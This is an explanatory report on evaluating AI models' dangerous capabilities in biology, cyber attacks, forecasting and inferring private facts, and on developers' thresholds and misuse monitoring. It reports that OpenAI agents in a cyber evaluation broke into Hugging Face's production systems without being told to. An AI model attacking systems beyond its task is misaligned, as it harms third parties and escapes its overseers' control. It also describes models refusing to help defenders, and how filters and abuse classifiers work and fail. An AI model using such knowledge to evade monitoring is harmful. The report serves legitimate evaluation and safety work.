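The abstract's claim that all the agents outperformed the median expert on all three tasks is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the task of evading the checks on every attempt, so their ability to do it is unknown. Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of the fragment-design attempts, and its perfect score covers only the attempts it accepted.

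The researchers then tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs to join DNA fragments from a commercial kit, while a person photographed the robot's deck, ran the programs and passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The success rate was higher than in the computer simulation, probably because the model could correct its programs until they ran. The simulation score therefore underestimated what the model could do in practice. However, the experiment was a standard procedure with instructions supplied, and a person did everything the robot couldn't.

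### What happens when novices use a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a computer-based study in which people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did coding tasks under one condition or the other.

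Models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a success rate of 18%. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level, which is still a large effect.

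The next table shows average scores on four of the problem sets. Experts had the internet but no models.

| Problem set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best) |
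| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best) |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model knows as much as a virologist. On two of the sets, the novices did much worse than the best model did alone, probably because they rejected its good answers or prompted it poorly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out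 which materials to request. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of people reached the step with models than without.

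### Why the two studies differ

Both groups of novices used systems from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. The tasks are a better explanation. A benchmark question written by an expert already contains the right technical terms and a clear problem, and the task ends when the model answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

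The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The measured benefit of having a model also depends on what the comparison group has to work with. On one of the eight problem sets in the computer-based study, all the novices received the scientific paper that described the method, and the models' advantage disappeared (0.534 with a model, 0.582 without). The result is uncertain because the researchers had left out part of the instructions for that set and some models refused. But it suggests that much of the models' value came from finding the right source, which helps less when a good source is easy to find.

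The statistics exaggerate the contrast. When 55.3% of people can grow cells without models, models can multiply the success rate by at most about 1.8, because it can't exceed 100%, whereas a control group with a 5% success rate leaves room for a twentyfold increase. An odds ratio is also larger than a ratio of success rates whenever models help. For growing cells, the ratio of success rates is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.8.

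### What the laboratory trial leaves open

With only nine completions, the trial could not precisely measure how models affected completion of the full sequence. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so models could have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

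After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice has a 20% chance of completing a task without a language model, her estimated chance with one is 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. A large jump, such as from 20% to 80%, is therefore unlikely, but the interval doesn't rule out a doubling. The statistical model gives a probability of about 86% that language models helped at all.

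The interval applies only to people and models like those in the trial. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph to a model. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, since later models, specialized biology tools and more practiced users could all do better. The trial could also make the task look easier than it is, because it simplified some steps and supplied a furnished laboratory, whereas anyone who wanted to cause harm would first have to obtain the equipment and materials.

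The computer-based scores thus overestimated what these novices could do with a model in a laboratory, but the trial was too small to estimate by how much. The trial also shows why developers run trials with people. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's small novice trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

### Hacking tests and real attacks

Test scores should predict real harm better in cyber security than in biology, because the attack is a computer program. A tester can run it against a vulnerable system and see whether it works.

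*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 430 known vulnerabilities. For each one, a model had to find and explain the flaw, then produce a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and finally write an exploit that uses the flaw to do damage. The researchers checked a sample of the results by running them against both the vulnerable software and a repaired version. A result counted only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one.

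Defenders need proofs of concept to confirm that a flaw exists, but some are almost finished attacks. Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept from 1, which only triggers the flaw, to 4, which achieves an attacker's goal with trivial changes. The researchers tested this scale by giving two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a working proof of concept and asking for an exploit. With a level 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. At level 3, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 of 24. This experiment directly measures how much one completed step helps an attacker with the next, which most tests assume.

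The study scores ability and refusal separately. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the low-risk ones, so they completed no risky tasks. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests in the checked sample. The other two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, refused less consistently than the five and succeeded on 22% and 41%, respectively.

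A score of zero here is weak evidence about a model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78% of the safe tasks it accepted, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8, and there is no reason to think its skill would vanish on risky ones. For the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the company's filters or automatic switches to another model, rather than the model explicitly refusing. The zero therefore applies to the product as sold, and would no longer hold if someone bypassed the filter or stole the model.

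Even a checked exploit is only one part of most attacks. An intruder has to find a way in, move between machines, avoid detection and reach something valuable. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all ten only 35% of the time. But an agent can often try again, and with two independent attempts per step, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and at the whole attack 90% of the time. So a model that scores high on short challenges could complete most long attacks or only a minority, depending on whether it notices its mistakes and whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders. In mid-2025 models seemed bad at recovering from mistakes. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, 83 of 90 successful solutions came on the first submission, and a second or third try rarely helped.

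A network range is a simulated network that tests whether an agent can complete the whole chain of attack steps, from first access to a final target. The UK AI Security Institute uses one to test leading models. Shanghai AI Lab also tested complete attacks, from surveying a target to evading its defenses, and concluded that none of its mid-2025 models had reached its early-warning level for cyber attacks.

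That conclusion is now out of date. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a cyber security evaluation, and nobody had told them to attack the company. The incident shows that agents can successfully attack a real organization, though a single case can't show how often they would succeed. Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to help with the defense, but the models refused, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

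There is less evidence about novices in cyber security than in biology. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight from its model Claude Mythos Preview. This resembles the result of a novice trial, but it comes from the developer and has no comparison group. The task also required no equivalent of the manual skills that the novices in the laboratory struggled with.

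### Could financial or event forecasts stand in for these tests?

Forecasting questions are harmless, and models rarely refuse them. If forecasting scores predicted dangerous ability, testers could avoid handling hazardous material.

Existing results allow a rough estimate of how well forecasting scores would predict hazardous biology knowledge. In the common-factor model, if two tests share only general capability, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with general capability. ForecastBench correlated with the Epoch index at 0.68, and hazardous biology knowledge correlated with Ren and colleagues' general score at 0.875. The expected correlation between forecasting and hazardous biology knowledge is therefore 0.68 × 0.875, or about 0.60. Forecasting would then account for about 35% of the variation in hazardous knowledge, compared with 77% for the general score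 alone. Forecasts in the Freeciv game, which correlated with the index at 0.48, would account for about 18%. These numbers are only approximate because the two general scores come from different sets of models, but on this estimate, forecasting would be a worse stand-in than the standard benchmarks developers already run.

Forecasting would be more useful if it shared something with dangerous tasks beyond general capability, such as skill at combining scattered evidence. If the same models took both kinds of test, a partial correlation would show this by removing the part that general capability explains:

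partial correlation = (r_FH − r_FG × r_HG) / √[(1 − r_FG²) × (1 − r_HG²)]

If forecasting (F) and the hazardous biology test (H) correlated at 0.60, their partial correlation controlling for general capability (G) would be about zero, and forecasting scores would add nothing to the general capability score. If they correlated at 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and forecasting scores would add information. None of the biology and cyber studies described here included a financial or event-forecasting task, so they do not provide the actual correlation.

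Share-price predictions look less promising than event forecasts as a sign of risk. FinBERT's high hit rate on headlines would be a false alarm here too. Strong general models did not reliably trade better in *LiveTradeBench*, so a capable model could also trade poorly and be missed.

Any indirect measure of dangerous ability also fails when something changes that ability but not the model's other abilities. Extra training made one model much better at predictions about AI research than a stronger general model, and similar training on hacking or virology could make a model more dangerous without improving its election forecasts. A filter that blocked every exploit would reduce the danger without making those forecasts worse.

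## How should a test be designed, and when should its result trigger safeguards?

To draw conclusions about risk, a tester should first decide which skill the risk depends on, then build a test that measures it. Many researchers instead find a large set of headlines or settled bets, score models on it, and only then ask what the score means.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists needed the idea because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from people's answers. A test may leave out part of the skill, as a driving test in an empty parking lot would. It may also measure something extra, such as reading ability in a mathematics exam written in long, difficult sentences.

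Lopez-Lira and Tang's 93% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 can tell good company news from bad. It is a flawed measure of "stock forecasting" because it leaves out what investors already expect and rises with the number of stocks in the portfolio.

Event forecasting has the same problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined 6,402 ForecastBench questions in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and found that 3,353 were about security and defense. Nearly all of these came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. A model could therefore rank high mainly by extrapolating from conflict statistics. The researchers found little evidence that good scores on current forecasting benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general.

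### A test built around one claim

To find out whether a model can combine scattered public text well enough to expose people's secrets, a tester can check whether it reaches correct conclusions that no single document supports. In a harmless version of this test, the model reads 50 documents about a company and estimates how likely the company is to announce a factory closure within six months. The tester drops any question that can be answered from a single document.

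The announcements must come after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the cutoff date that developers publish may not be reliable. They publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and later rounds of training can add newer information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. That date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Using only announcements made after the model's release is safer. A compromise is to use those made at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

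The score then needs baselines. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, by Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), introduces FABench, which asks models questions from a past date and lets them search only for what was public by then. It converts Brier scores to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. Three models without search scored between 59.1 and 61.3 on 300 prediction-market questions from March 2026. Only 22% of the questions turned out yes, and giving that probability every time would have scored 58.4. Most of the models' gain over 50 therefore came from knowing that most of these events wouldn't happen.

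A fair human baseline requires giving people the same documents as the model and enough time to read them. If a model can look up what human forecasters think, its score may only show that it copied them. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the prediction-market price and measuring how much it improves on that price, which shows what the model adds to existing forecasts. FABench instead blocks prediction-market sites, which tests how well the model does without those forecasts.

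A test should also give the model the tools a real user would have. In FABench's main set of 287 questions, dated July 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of eight models without search, at 55.0, and Kimi K3 was second to last, at 51.4. With search they scored 57.5 and 57.2, so a test without search would have underestimated Kimi K3 by 5.8 points. The gain from search correlated weakly with a model's score without search (rank correlation 0.24) and strongly with the number of pages the model read (0.83).

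Refusals can hide ability too. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol left more than 20 of the 287 questions unanswered, mostly because they declined political ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to run its own risk tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

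The last part of the design is a second task that requires the same skill in a harmful setting. The tester could invent people, write 50 posts for each, and ask the model where each person works. No single post should reveal the answer. The number of clues and the amount of irrelevant text should match the company task, so that only the subject differs. Because the people are invented, a correct answer doesn't expose anyone.

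The comparison is more informative with a control task, which could be answering hard questions about one long document. That requires careful reading but no combining of sources. If control scores predict success with the invented people just as accurately as the factory forecasts do, the forecasts provide no specific evidence about the model's ability to combine clues. If the forecasts predict it better, they could serve as a harmless early warning. When a model does badly on the forecasts but well on the invented people, the tester should rely on the second result because that task is closer to the harm.

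### How replayed questions leak their answers

The cleanest test is to ask a model about future events, but the outcomes can take months to arrive. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, which means asking the model to forecast from a past date, using questions whose answers are now known. The model may have memorized those answers, or it may find them through search, because web pages can change without changing their dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January–September 2024, they got a page dated January 14 that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

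The order of search results can also reveal later events, even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The top result had the wrong date, which a careful check could catch. But another page explained how the Electoral College works, and the search engine probably ranked it high only because of what happened in 2021.

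FABench limits leaks of later information by using an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the question date, and a ranking method that uses only those pages. It adds web search, but a separate language model first checks each page for later information. That model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favor pages that support the right answer. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 page results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, only 14 pages had passed the first review but were judged in the second to reveal later events. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that models got from the archive and web search together, so leaks through the web can't explain most of it.

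### Questions chosen after the fact

A question can reveal its answer by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A model that has the test date can therefore deduce the answer without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another. They recommend keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

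Questions written from news reports have a related flaw, because reporters seldom write about what didn't happen. One data set includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even simple classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on the data set's yes-or-no questions by exploiting such shortcuts.

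FABench is designed to pick events from calendars, news and markets dated before the forecast date, and to set numerical cutoffs by fixed rules. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. But in the first release, the AI agents that wrote the questions on five subjects could search the open web, and they wrote some questions with the outcome visible.

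The benchmark is also vulnerable to small errors in the models' stated cutoffs. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, within weeks of the question date, and it scored highest without search, possibly because its training data included more recent news, which is legitimate. Wang and colleagues argue that no model had memorized the outcomes, since the best score without search was only five points above always answering 50%. This rules out widespread memorization, but a model that had memorized a handful of outcomes could have the same score.

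### When one event settles many questions

Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. In the extreme case where 100 questions depend entirely on an election with even odds, an honest forecaster answers 50% to all of them and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers 0% or 100% accordingly gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1, for a worse average of 0.5. But if five models each pick a side at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and tops the ranking.

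This can happen without deliberate gambling, because among many overconfident models, some will be overconfident in the direction that turned out right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods, each with its own forecast date, because the same gamble is unlikely to succeed in every period.

FABench limits the number of questions about related events, but its main set has a single forecast date. Search helped less consistently on an earlier set of 232 questions, dated March 1, 2026. It lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 54.1 to 52.6 with the archive and to 53.6 with the web, whereas in July it raised the model's score by about four points. The March runs allowed fewer searches and used an older version of the system, which may explain the difference. Until someone repeats the July test on other dates, the finding that search helps every model is provisional.

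Averaging can also hide the ability to foresee rare events, which is often the skill that matters most for risk. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even bets and 50 events that each have a 5% chance, scored so that lower is better. A model that foresees every rare event perfectly but can only answer 50% on the even bets scores about 0.125. A model that has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even bets scores about 0.10, and ranks higher. A tester interested in rare disasters should report the rare-event questions separately.

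### How many predictions are enough?

Suppose a model predicts whether shares will rise or fall, and its true accuracy is 53%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that it beats a coin toss (the test's power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive if it doesn't. The number of independent predictions needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)]² / (0.53 − 0.50)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 2,200. Detecting an accuracy of 51.5% would take about 8,700, because halving the advantage quadruples the number. With only 500 predictions, the tester would miss the 53% model almost three times out of four.

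Predictions about stocks on the same day aren't independent. If a model rates most companies' news as good on a day when the whole market falls, most of its predictions fail together. When a test has m predictions a day, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them being right, then

effective number = actual number / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 100 stocks a day and a ρ of just 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 100 predictions are worth about 17 independent ones. The tester would need about 13,000 predictions over 130 trading days instead of 2,200 over 22. Adding stocks hardly helps, since even 1,000 a day would be worth only about 20 independent predictions. Testing over more days would help, and so would scoring each stock's return relative to the market, which removes much of the movement that stocks share.

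Small samples also limit comparisons with human forecasters. On the 54 FABench questions with a matching market price, six models with search scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it. When Wang and colleagues compared two versions of search for the same model on 233 questions, the margins of error were mostly between one and two points. With 54 questions, they would be about twice as wide. The models may be as good as the market, but this test doesn't show that any of them is better.

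For the paired tasks with factories and invented people, the number of models matters as well as the number of questions. If the true correlation between scores on the two tasks is 0.5, a tester needs about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models because their scores tend to be correlated.

### From a score to a decision

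OpenAI's framework defines two thresholds for each kind of ability it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

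OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert attacks and laboratory studies. It then advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The group uses "holistic judgment", so no score automatically triggers safeguards. Relying on judgment lets the group discount a flawed test, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to predict or check.

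OpenAI is more explicit about uncertainty in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that the model is above it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as above the threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

A simple calculation supports this approach. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, L the loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Safeguards that fully prevent the loss are worth adding if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

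p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 50 times the cost, the developer should act once p exceeds about 2%. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, treats the ability as absent unless there is strong evidence for it. If a model gets 51% of 500 predictions right, the result isn't significant, but it is consistent with a true accuracy of 55%, so a developer should not treat it as evidence of safety.

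### Two decisions from September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

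OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. But Astra might have seen those flaws in training, and the threshold concerns unknown flaws. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The test's name dates the flaws to June–August 2026, after the April cutoff that Wang and colleagues list for Astra. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

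Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. This result is much closer to the wording of the threshold than a score of 100% on old flaws. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes only these tests, so the decision still required a judgment about how far the result extends to other systems.

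The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, after setting new security requirements, it restarted a large training run. It announced the Critical rating four days later. It released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

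Anthropic published its own findings on September 1. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic concluded that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that to reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon.

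A model found to be below the higher threshold was still released with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it identifies, on designing RNA sequences, was from May. Claims about whether a model can replace experts need tests with people, which are slow. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices took eight weeks. Anthropic published the system cards for Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The last two were less than six weeks apart, which is too short for a trial of that length. When releases are this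 close together, a developer has to rely on results from an older model, use faster tests, or delay the release.

### Should prediction have its own threshold?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither sets a threshold for forecasting events, predicting markets or inferring facts about people.

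OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to harm and be measurable. The harm must be severe, impossible at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Deanonymization meets four of these criteria fairly well. Lermen and colleagues measured it, their system cost only a few dollars per person, and nobody can make a name secret again once it is public.

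Unmasking one person can lead to job loss or arrest, which is a disaster for that person but far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A government that unmasked every critic in a country could do harm on a much larger scale, though nobody has documented a case in which a language model made this possible. The governance framework's threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Exposing a network of informants could meet it, but harm spread over thousands of unrelated victims would not count as one incident. This is a reason to base the threshold on the number of people exposed instead of the number killed.

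The case for a threshold on financial prediction is weaker. A market crash could easily cost more than $1 billion, but the fear is that many traders relying on the same model would cause one, and a test of one model's accuracy can't detect how many traders rely on it. FinBERT would also have crossed a threshold based on daily hit rates.

The main argument for setting a threshold on event forecasting scores is that good forecasts help people plan, including people who plan attacks. But good forecasts also help hospitals and aid agencies plan, and no one has shown that better forecasts make any particular attack more likely to succeed. Because forecasting scores depend partly on general capability, a threshold would also tend to flag strong models that developers already test for more specific dangers.

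Safeguards can hinder legitimate work even when the threshold is right. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security. Protections against inference about people could interfere more, because historians, journalists and fraud investigators all work out facts that a text doesn't state. In Ko and colleagues' tests, when the user named a person, an instruction to protect privacy more than halved the share of tasks that Claude completed.

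OpenAI faced a similar choice over persuasion, which had its own threshold in the first version of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI removed it in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many needed a society-wide response. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for society to act doesn't excuse the developer from acting. Manipulation has since returned to the governance framework as a category without capability levels. OpenAI believes monitoring models in use may address it better than testing before release.

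Inference about people could begin in the same way, or as one of OpenAI's "research categories", which are abilities it studies without yet setting a threshold. Developers could then run a standard test on each new model and publish the results. If they later set a threshold, they should base it on a harmful task, such as correctly naming a given share of people who tried to stay anonymous. Most of the accounts in the test should have no match among the candidates, so that a system scores badly if it names people without enough evidence.

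## How should these capabilities be monitored in deployment?

A test before release can measure whether a model can work out where an invented person lives, but it can't show who will ask that about a real person, what software they will connect to the model, or what they will do with the answer. Monitoring after release should cover how people use the model, how its abilities change as others add tools and software, and how it affects markets and people. The developer has the usage records, and anyone with access to the model can retest its abilities. Exchanges, regulators and the people harmed have most of the evidence of its effects.

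### What a developer can see

Suppose someone pastes ten forum comments into a chatbot and asks which city the writer lives in. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which check users' requests for possible harm and check Claude's replies before or after delivery. Checking replies matters because agents sometimes identify people without being asked. But even with both the request and the reply, the developer can't tell whether the user is a stranger or the writer checking what her own posts reveal.

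The account's history may show why a user is asking. A user who has asked about 400 writers, all critics of one government, isn't checking her own posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account, banned that June, whose user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned the posters' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, each with a confidence rating. Staab and colleagues tested this kind of attribute inference on Reddit comments. A single batch could pass for market research, but the account was being used to build a commercial platform for surveillance of people in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

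Some abuse is visible only when accounts are examined together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network and removed it.

Checking account histories and patterns across accounts works best for detecting people who make many requests. A man looking for a former partner has one target and may need only three or four questions, so the volume of his requests would not identify him.

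### Why an analyst and a stalker look alike

Monitors can recognize a request for a working exploit by what it asks the model to produce. Requests to infer facts about people are harder to recognize, because they are ordinary questions about a text and the answer is just a city, an employer or a name. For example, a fraud investigator and a seller who wants to punish a reviewer may both ask, in the same words, which of three sellers wrote an anonymous review. The text of the request doesn't show who is asking, whether they have a right to know, or what they will do with the answer.

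Developers' rules depend on these facts. Anthropic revised its rules in October 2026, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new examples draw partly on surveillance the company had observed over the past year. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026), the policy forbids tracking people without consent, building surveillance tools, and using Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or charge. It allows tracking with consent, fraud monitoring, content moderation, journalism and legal research. These distinctions are sensible, but a classifier can't verify consent or a user's claim to be a journalist.

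Classifiers also flag harmless conversations and miss concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model that rated how concerning each conversation was. Across groups of similar conversations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because the personal details made them look like attempts to target someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the second model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that both share.

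### What happens when abuse is rare

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 99% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are abusive. The detector flags 99 of those and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend more than 8,000 hours to find those 99 requests.

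For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, a thousandth of the original rate. No classifier is likely to achieve this when the investigator and the vengeful seller send identical requests.

A further check helps if it uses new evidence. Suppose the developer checks the account history behind every flag, and this check has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently. About 98 abusive and 1,000 harmless requests remain flagged, so about one flag in 11 is correct. If a human investigator then reviews those requests with the same error rates, about nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct. A second classifier that read only the same request would add much less, because it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

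The response to a flag should depend on how strong the evidence is. A flag that is right once in 1,000 times may justify leaving a name out of a reply, but not closing an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists responses from warning a user to limiting, suspending or ending access. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic did not act automatically on the groups of conversations their system found, since a group may include people who have done nothing wrong.

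### Studying use without reading conversations

Clio, Tamkin and colleagues' system, lets a developer study millions of conversations without having people read them. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then converts the summaries into embeddings and uses them to group summaries with similar meanings. Another model gives each group a title and a description, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Clio also drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.

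The Clio system assigned 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so such a system is cheap enough to use regularly.

However, its protections make it nearly useless for measuring rare abuse. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is abusive, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three abusive ones, which would never appear if the smallest group allowed is 50 conversations. The developer would need a sample of about 5 million to expect 50 abusive conversations, and those 50 would also have to be similar enough to form one group.

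When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, which lets the few staff with access trace results back to individual accounts. The privacy promises in Anthropic's help pages, such as that employees can't see raw conversations, apply to research on broad patterns, not to abuse detection.

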